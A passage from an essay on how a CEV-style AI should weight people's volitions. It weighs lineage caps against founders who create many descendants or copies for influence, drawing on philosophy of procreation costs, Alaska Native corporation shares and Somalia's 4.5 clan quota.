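Whenever someone joins the extrapolation base, others give up some weight. Everyone gives up the same amount under equal counting, while under a cap the loss falls on the new member's relatives. Philosophers have had a similar debate about the cost of children, which bears on whether either arrangement is fair.

Eric Rakowski argued in *Equal Justice* (1991) that parents should provide for the children they choose to have. Everyone should start life with a fair share of resources, but if two people decide to have a child, it seems unfair to make strangers give up as much for it as the parents do. Hillel Steiner, who defends a right to an equal share of the value of natural resources in *An Essay on Rights* (1994), would also charge parents for the claims their children bring.

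Applied to weight, this suggests taking the founder's own unit first. That works well for one child, who can have the founder's full unit. With ten children, the founder's unit covers a tenth of what they need, and with 1,000 it covers 0.1%. If those 1,000 children each have a full unit and their views match the founder's at 0.3, the founder gives up one unit and gains the equivalent of 300.

A parent can often earn enough to support another child, but a founder has only one unit of weight to give up and can't get more. The rest of the weight for the founder's descendants has to come from someone else. If it comes from the children, the designers are back to one unit per lineage, and nearly all of the loss falls on people who didn't choose the size of their family. If it comes from the neighbours, the result is almost the same as counting everyone equally. The designers could charge founders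 money instead, but that would amount to selling influence over the future to the people most likely to want a lot of it.

In *Rights, Equality and Procreation* (1995), Paula Casal and Andrew Williams argue that justice need not require others to subsidise parents whose children benefit everyone, but may allow a tax on parents whose choices threaten to produce a public bad. A high cap resembles such a tax because it leaves people alone as long as their children make no noticeable difference to anyone else's weight, and applies when one founder's decisions start to matter to billions of people. Unlike the tax, however, the cap burdens mostly the children rather than the parents.

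Serena Olsaretti argues in *Children as Public Goods?* (2013) that if everyone shares the benefits of children, it can be unfair to leave parents with the costs. Children grow up to pay taxes that support other people's pensions, and societies arrange this deliberately.

Her argument doesn't transfer neatly, because a pensioner benefits from a worker's taxes whether or not the worker has any weight in a CEV. But it does make it harder to justify welcoming a neighbour's children as future workers while refusing to give up any influence to them. One more child in a base of 8.2 billion reduces everyone else's weight by only about one part in 8.2 billion. Couples with similar numbers of children also dilute one another's weight about equally. Neither point applies to Dr. Evil, because his archived copies pay no taxes and his neighbours have made no copies.

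### Communities where large families are normal

A cap that applies to everyone can still affect some communities much more than others. Some Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jewish communities average about six children per woman. CPAG argued that the British limit discriminated against people with religious or moral objections to birth control, and a low lineage cap would face the same criticism.

Comparing a community where every couple has two children with one where every couple has six shows how large the effect could be. In this example, people marry within their own community, three generations are alive at a time, and membership is fractional (half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild). In the two-child community, a founder, the children and the grandchildren add up to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 members. In the six-child community, the total is 1 + 3 + 9 = 13, and each new generation is three times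 as large as the last.

The table shows the fraction of a full unit each person in the six-child community would have under hard caps of 3, 50 and 820,000 members. Each lineage in the two-child community always has three members, so everyone in it has a full unit.

| Youngest generation | Members per lineage | Cap of 3 | Cap of 50 | Cap of 820,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandchildren | 13 | 23% | 100% | 100% |
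| Great-grandchildren | 39 | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Fourth generation | 117 | 3% | 43% | 100% |
| Fifth generation | 351 | 1% | 14% | 100% |

A cap of 3 prevents the six-child community from gaining any weight through growth. If both communities had the same number of founders, the six-child community would have 13 times as many people as the other by the great-grandchildren's generation, but the same total weight. The two-parent rule, with its gap of 64 to 1, has a similar effect.

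Some people might welcome a cap because it stops a group from gaining power by raising its birth rate, one of the methods on Baum's list. But it also penalises everyone whose faith or customs favour large families, including those who have never thought about power. The rule would suit people from small families, who would probably find it easy to call neutral. Shulman and Bostrom warn that anyone who wants to privilege humans over digital minds should first reflect on how earlier generations justified oppressing other groups. The same caution seems appropriate when a majority proposes a cap that will hardly affect its own members.

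The British judges recognised that a neutrally worded rule can discriminate through its effects. The two-child limit affected more women than men, so the government had to rebut a presumption of sex discrimination. The designers of a CEV would likewise need a good reason for a cap that mainly affected a few religious minorities.

They have such a reason only if the lower cap gives everyone else much more protection. To hold 1% of a base of 8.2 billion, a founder who evades the cap through front founders needs about 100 lineages if the cap is 820,000, 1.6 million if it is 50, and 27 million if it is 3. Recruiting 100 people in secret may be possible, so a cap of 820,000 could be too generous. But it is hard to imagine anyone secretly recruiting 1.6 million, so lowering the cap from 50 to 3 adds little protection except against the growth of whole communities.

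A cap between 50 and 820,000 works better. With a cap of 8,200, a founder would need about 10,000 fronts. The six-child community would not reach that cap until the eighth generation, about 200 years after the starting date. With a cap of 820,000, it would take 13 generations, or 325 years. If the starting date is recent, the designers could therefore lower the cap a hundredfold without affecting any family that grows through ordinary births. Even a donor with 3,000 children would stay under the lower cap, because fractional membership counts them as 1,500 members of his lineage.

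Under either of these limits, a community can still gain weight by growing. A million people who tripled their numbers every generation would outnumber today's world population after nine generations, or about 225 years. Others may dislike that prospect, but it would take millions of separate decisions, not one founder's, and the children are free to leave the community or have smaller families.

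### Capping only founders who wanted influence

The designers could spare large families by applying a cap only to founders who demonstrably created people to gain influence over the AI. They could then set the cap as low as one unit. It would apply to Dr. Evil, but not to the mothers in the British case or to any religious community in which people have children for other reasons.

The main practical weakness of an intent rule is that motives are easy to hide and often mixed. Xu Bo told a judge that he wanted sons to take over his business, and a founder who wanted influence could say the same. The AI might be able to read a founder's motives more reliably than a court, but the rule would still not cover the scientist who splits into trillions of copies to test hypotheses.

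The rule also fits badly with Powell's reasoning. Suppose two founders each have 10,000 children, one because he loves children and the other because he wants to influence the AI. Each child of the first would have full weight, and each child of the second would have a ten-thousandth of a unit. The two groups differ only in their fathers' motives, for which none of the children is responsible. A limit based on numbers at least treats both groups alike.

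Presuming bad intent from a family's size would be worse. In *Jimenez v. Weinberger* (1974), the U.S. government defended a rule that denied social security benefits to some children born outside marriage by saying that it prevented spurious claims. The Supreme Court struck the rule down. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but excluding a whole class of children also excludes those with genuine claims. If the designers cared about intent, they would have to prove it for each founder.

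Intent is more useful for deciding whether to punish the founder. A court could fine or imprison someone who mass-produced people to gain influence, without reducing the children's weight. That would answer Powell's objection, but it would not protect the neighbours from a founder willing to go to prison for influence over the future. To protect them, the designers still need a limit that applies whatever the founder intended.

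### What everyone else loses without a cap

Without a cap, a prolific founder's neighbours have the same kind of complaint as the founder's children have under one. They lose influence because of someone else's decision that they had no say in. If Dr. Evil makes a trillion copies of himself and nobody caps them, each of the other 8.2 billion people loses more than 99% of their weight in a week.

Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar problem with a universal basic income. If digital minds that reproduce rapidly have at least as strong a claim to the income as humans do, an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. They think preventing this would require some combination of unequal treatment and limits on reproduction. A smaller share of the weight in a CEV wouldn't by itself starve people, but it could leave them at the mercy of a majority that wants their resources.

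Comparing how much each person loses doesn't settle whose complaint is stronger, because neighbours lose more in absolute terms and copies lose more in proportion to what they would otherwise have. A share cap of 0.01% lowers each copy's share of the total weight by about one trillionth compared with equal counting, while removing the cap lowers each neighbour's share by about 121 trillionths. But the cap takes away 99.99% of a copy's weight, and removing it takes away about 99.2% of a neighbour's.

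Counting complaints doesn't settle the question either, because Dr. Evil chose how many copies to make. If he had made ten trillion, their case would look ten times as strong, even though nobody's claim would be more reasonable.

The neighbours can also argue that they had their weight before the founder acted. Taken alone, this is a weak argument, because every newborn takes a little weight from people already alive, and hardly anyone thinks that wrongs them. The roughly 130 million births a year add about 1.6% to the base, before subtracting deaths. But those births are spread across well over 100 million families, none of which can decide the outcome. Dr. Evil's neighbours lose nearly all their weight to one person's decision, and they can't do the same unless they have the same technology and as much storage.

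When an ordinary couple have a sixth child, the neighbours have almost no complaint, but a low cap would give the child a serious one. When a founder creates a million people, the neighbours' complaint begins to justify reducing those people's weight, though the reduction still hurts them and they don't deserve it. They can fairly complain of being treated badly, but their complaint is against the founder, who created them knowing how little weight each would have.

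## Alaska Native shares and Somali clan quotas

Since 1971, Alaska Native families have held fixed blocks of votes in the corporations that manage their land, however many members each family has. Somali leaders have divided parliament among clans in fixed shares since 2000, without counting each clan's members. Both arrangements are closer to one unit per lineage than to a high cap, so ordinary large families notice them.

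### A hundred shares for everyone alive in 1971

After oil was discovered on Alaska's North Slope in the late 1960s, a pipeline had to cross land that Alaska Natives claimed. Congress settled the claims with the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act (ANCSA), which President Nixon signed on 18 December 1971. The settlement provided about 44 million acres and almost $1 billion, according to *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Twelve regional corporations and more than 200 village corporations took over the land and most of the money. A thirteenth regional corporation, for Natives living outside Alaska, received money but no land.

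Under title 43 of the U.S. Code, each Native enrolled in a region received 100 shares in that region's corporation. Enrolment was open to US citizens with at least one quarter Alaska Native ancestry who were alive when the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act (ANCSA) was signed on 18 December 1971. About 79,000 people became shareholders. Blair (2016), in *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations*, explains that the Act settled a legal claim, so it covered only the people who had the claim at the time.

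Each share carries an equal vote for the board of directors, so someone with 100 shares has 100 times the say of someone with one. Holders cannot sell their shares, but they can leave them to anyone by will or give them to a child, grandchild, great-grandchild, niece, nephew, brother or sister. If an heir is neither a Native nor a descendant of one, the shares carry no votes until they pass to someone who is one or the other.

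Suppose two sisters, Ruth and Mary, both enrolled in 1971 and married men without shares. Ruth has one child, who has one child. Mary has five children, who each have four children. If everyone leaves their shares to their children in equal parts, the result is the same as per stirpes division.

| Holder | Votes each, Ruth's line | Votes each, Mary's line |
|---|---|---|
| The sister | 100 | 100 |
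| Her children | 100 | 20 |
| Her grandchildren | 100 | 5 |

Each line still has 100 votes after two generations, but Mary's 20 grandchildren have five each and their second cousin has 100.

Real families don't have to divide shares equally. Mary could leave all 100 to her eldest daughter, and the other four children would have no vote. KTOO (2022) describes Angela Michaud, a director of Sealaska, the regional corporation for southeast Alaska. Directors must be shareholders, and she qualified with a single share her grandmother had given her.

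Gifts and inheritance usually spread the votes over more people. The Bristol Bay corporation grew from about 5,500 original shareholders to 12,000 by 2025, although it had issued no new shares to descendants. But the number of shareholders in the Calista corporation fell from 13,306 in 1982 to 12,602 some 30 years later. Some shareholders told GAO they feared that fewer and fewer people would be able to vote or would take an interest in the corporations.

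### How the corporations let descendants in

The original Act did not provide for issuing shares to people born later. Congress changed this in 1988, finding that each corporation's shareholders should decide whether Natives born after the signing could take part. Another amendment in 1992 let corporations include descendants with less than one quarter Native ancestry.

A corporation can give each newcomer up to 100 shares. It can also attach conditions, such as cancelling the shares when the holder dies, forbidding gifts, or limiting or removing the votes. Blair points out that cancelling shares at death reduces dilution and stops one person from accumulating many votes through inheritance.

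By 1992, Arctic Slope, NANA and Doyon had opened their rolls to people born after 1971. Sealaska followed in 2007, Ahtna by 2008 and Calista in 2015. Bristol Bay and Bering Straits voted to do so on 4 October 2025, bringing the total to eight of the 12 regional corporations in Alaska.

The results varied widely. Schoenfeld (2007) reports a "solid majority" at Sealaska, where some 5,000 people stood to gain shares. Calista's certified count was 411,786 of the 737,671 shares in favour, or about 56% (Calista Corporation, 2015). Bristol Bay's chief executive, Jason Metrokin, put support there at about 86% in KDLG's *Bristol Bay Native Corporation opens enrollment to descendants* (2025). In 1995, shareholders of Goldbelt, the Juneau corporation, rejected new shares for later-born Natives (*Sierra v. Goldbelt, Inc.*).

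Support for opening the rolls grew slowly in Bristol Bay. Bristol Bay Native Corporation (2024) reports that among people it surveyed, 27% were in favour in 1984, 47% in 1994, 69% in 2014 and 72% in 2024. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the surveys asked somewhat different questions and the 2024 survey also included descendants. The electorate had also changed. By 2024 about 60% of shareholders had received their shares by gift or inheritance, and the corporation thought many of them had relatives who had received no shares.

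Opponents mostly worried about smaller dividends and weaker votes. Some also argued that new shares were unnecessary because families could already pass on the old ones. Supporters replied that closed rolls shut out the young, and that people with shares of their own would be more likely to keep up their culture and protect their land.

The same shares carry both votes and dividends, so it is hard to tell how much of the resistance was about influence. In 2014, half the people surveyed in Bristol Bay said their support depended on the corporation protecting benefits such as dividends. A cap in a CEV would affect only influence, so people may object to sharing it less strongly than the Alaskan votes suggest.

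### How much the newcomers dilute the old votes

Bristol Bay gives each descendant 20 shares for life instead of the original 100. If the 12,000 descendants it expects all enrol, they will hold 240,000 shares, compared with about 550,000 original ones. Once they are all 18 and can vote, they will have roughly 30% of the votes. At 100 shares each, they would have had nearly 70%.

Bering Straits chose to give each descendant 50 shares. BSNC's *Shareholder Resolution* (2025), the corporation's guide to the vote, expects the number of shareholders to triple from 8,300 within five years and warns that original shares will lose voting strength. If the 16,600 new shareholders are all descendants, they would hold 830,000 shares, compared with the roughly 633,000 issued to the 6,333 people originally enrolled. The new shares would then carry about 57% of the votes. BSNC's *2025 Annual Meeting Election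 Results* (2025) reports that the resolution passed anyway.

These reforms restore some of the advantage of large families. Suppose Ruth and Mary have died, and all their descendants are alive and were born after 1971. If each descendant receives 20 new shares, as at Bristol Bay, Ruth's line has 100 original shares and 40 new ones, while Mary's has 100 original shares and 500 new ones. Mary's line has 12.5 times as many people and about 4.3 times as many votes. In general, a line with *n* living descendants has 100 + 20*n* votes, with no upper limit.

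The advantage can begin while the children are small, because Bering Straits has no minimum age for enrolment and a custodian can vote a child's shares. A parent who is custodian for five young children could cast 250 extra votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey saw no reason to give parents more power for having more children, but here parents gain it because the shares are treated as the children's property.

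The corporations moved towards counting individuals but let existing holders keep their shares, so people still have unequal numbers of votes. In Bristol Bay, someone who inherited 100 original shares and then enrolled as a descendant would have 120 votes, while a cousin who enrolled but inherited nothing would have 20.

### Ancestry, adoption and the missing names

Opening the rolls also meant deciding who counted as a descendant. Sealaska at first required one quarter Native ancestry. If every generation marries non-Natives, the great-grandchildren of someone with only Native ancestors have one eighth and fail the requirement, although their parents met it with one quarter. Shareholders dropped the requirement in 2022 by 57% to 40%, according to the Juneau Empire. In a statement published by Sealaska, board chair Joe Nelson argued that most grandparents would have wanted to include "all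 their grandchildren, not just some of them". Michaud was the first to enroll under the new rule. She received 100 shares for life, and her four children can enroll when they come of age.

The corporations have mostly treated adoption generously. Bering Straits accepts people adopted into a shareholder's family before the age of 18, as well as people born into such a family and adopted by another. Either a genetic or a social tie to the lineage is therefore enough. Metrokin acknowledged that people had debated whether adoptees were Alaska Native, but he described Bristol Bay as a family type of corporation.

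A child whose parents belong to different corporations may qualify for new shares in both. Blair reports that every regional corporation issuing such shares allows a person to enrol in only one corporation, though anyone may also inherit shares in another. The child, or the parents on the child's behalf, must choose and cannot switch later. This rule is a simple way to handle descent through two parents, but it would weaken a lineage cap. Parents could enrol each child in whichever lineage was furthest below its limit, and a founder's 1,000 children could all choose their mothers' families.

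The original list also left people out. In 1970 about half of Alaska's 287 village communities had no satisfactory telecommunications, many people spoke little or no English, and others were away in the armed forces. Some never applied in time. Bering Straits thinks fewer than 30 people who missed enrolment in its region are still eligible, so the error there was small, but it took more than 50 years to correct. Isolated tribes would be the most likely to be left off a register of lineages.

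### Somalia's four and a half shares

Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, and the militias that fought over the country drew most of their support from particular clans. In 2000, delegates at a peace conference in Arta, Djibouti, used a formula known as 4.5 to fill a transitional parliament. Four large clan families, the Darod, Dir, Hawiye and Digil-Mirifle, each received one share, and all the remaining groups together received half a share. In the present lower house of 275 seats, each of the four clan families gets 61 seats and the remaining groups split 31.

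Nobody had a reliable count of each clan's members, and every clan had reason to exaggerate, so equal shares avoided an argument over numbers. Yudkowsky hoped that equal weight for individuals would settle a similar dispute over an AI, but in Somalia equality between clan families was easier to agree on. This supports the Arbital commenter's doubt that people would always settle on counting individuals. Weaker groups can lose from such a bargain, since those that received half a share had much less military power than the four that received full shares.

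Clan elders, rather than ordinary citizens, choose the members of parliament under this system, as allAfrica's *Somalia Pushes Ahead With Controversial Regional Elections Despite Opponent Boycott* (2026) explains. In recent elections, the elders have done this through delegates they pick. Clan membership passes from father to child, and people memorize their paternal ancestry. Elders usually settle doubts about someone's membership. A married woman keeps her father's clan while her children belong to her husband's, so both clans may question whether she can represent them.

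Clan genealogy doesn't always follow biological descent. Weaker groups have long attached themselves to stronger clans for protection, and some have adopted the host clan's ancestors as their own. A rule based on recognised clans would count them with their hosts, while one based on DNA would often separate them.

The half share covers groups as different as Bantu farmers (many of them descended from slaves), the Benadiri of the coastal towns, and low-status occupational groups such as the Gaboye. Their representatives object that half a share, one ninth of the seats, is far too little. UN humanitarian staff estimated in 2002 that minorities made up about a third of the population. If that is right, the average minority member has a quarter of the representation of the average member of the four large families. The estimate is old and rough, but not all the objections depend on it. Many find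 the formula insulting because it ranks them as half a clan, and the groups have to compete with one another for the same 31 seats.

### Direct voting in 2026

President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud's government wants to replace selection by elders with direct elections. Puntland, a semi-autonomous state in the north-east, and Mogadishu, the capital, have already held direct local elections, which allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026) treats as precedents for a national vote. In September the president said that the country had moved beyond clan-based power-sharing, according to Shabelle Media Network's *Somalia Has Moved Beyond Clan-Based Power Sharing, Hassan Sheikh Says* (2026).

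His opponents dispute the process at least as much as the principle. Ali (2026) reports in *Somalia* that parliament approved constitutional amendments in March that could delay elections and extend the terms of federal institutions. The original election deadline, 15 May according to WardheerNews' *Bridging Tradition and Democracy* (2026), passed without a national vote. Critics of the regional elections in South-West and Galmudug accused the government of using electoral reform to sideline its rivals. Even a supporter of direct elections concedes, in allAfrica's *Somalia's Political Crossroads* (2026), that the opposition's refusal stems partly from distrust of the government.

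In June the opposition proposed a compromise, which Mohamed (2026) describes in *Somalia’s Opposition Unveils New One-Person, One-Vote Electoral Proposal*. Voting would be direct throughout the country, but each clan family would keep its share of seats under the 4.5 formula however many voters it had. If one clan family had four million voters and another had two million, both would still fill 61 seats, so a voter in the larger one would have half as much influence as a voter in the smaller one. The plan would give each lineage a fixed share and divide it equally among that lineage's voters.

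The two sides had not agreed by 12 November. The information minister said that the government would compromise on technical matters but not on direct elections, and that opposition leaders from Puntland and Jubaland, a southern state, had not formally said whether they would take part (allAfrica, *Somalia Government Open to Election Compromise but Insists On One-Person-One-Vote, Minister Says*, 2026).

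The dispute suggests that going back to counting individuals can be risky for those who don't control the count. A clan quota guarantees a group some seats even if its opponents run the election. The designers of a CEV would face similar suspicion if they proposed lifting a cap, unless people trusted them, or the AI, to decide who counted as a separate person.

### Why a single run of CEV is different

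Congress created the Alaska Native shares to settle a land claim, and the delegates at Arta adopted clan quotas to help end a civil war. Neither system was designed to stop people from having children for influence. An extra child brought an Alaska Native family no votes under the original rules, but hardly anyone would have a child to gain a hundred votes in a regional corporation. Neither case can therefore show whether a cap would deter a determined founder.

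The Alaskan and Somali cases are better evidence about low caps. Mary's grandchildren have five votes each because their parents and grandmother had ordinary large families, and Somali minorities have little representation because of a bargain among stronger groups. Their complaints would also apply to a rule that gave every lineage one unit. A share cap of 0.01% would leave all of them at full weight, unless it treated a clan family as one lineage. Each of the four large clan families has millions of members, and the cap allows only 820,000 at full weight, so a recent starting date for lineages would matter a great deal in Somalia.

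The Alaskan votes also qualify the earlier worry that people with power would confirm whatever rule gave it to them. In eight regions, shareholders agreed to weaken their own votes by admitting more people, but those people were often their own children, nieces and nephews. Dr. Evil's neighbours would have no such ties to his copies, and they would give up almost all of their weight, not just part of it.

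Both systems also left time to reconsider. Congress amended the Act after 16 years, and Bristol Bay's shareholders took another 37 to use the change. Somalis are still arguing about 4.5 after 26 years. A CEV might run only once and then act on the result permanently. Yudkowsky intended the first result to be replaceable, but the volitions that could replace it would already be weighted by the cap. Alaska Natives born after 1971 could rely on Congress, which was not bound by the distribution of shares, to let the corporations reconsider. The designers of a CEV would have to provide for reconsideration in advance, for example by making the first set of weights expire after a fixed number of years.
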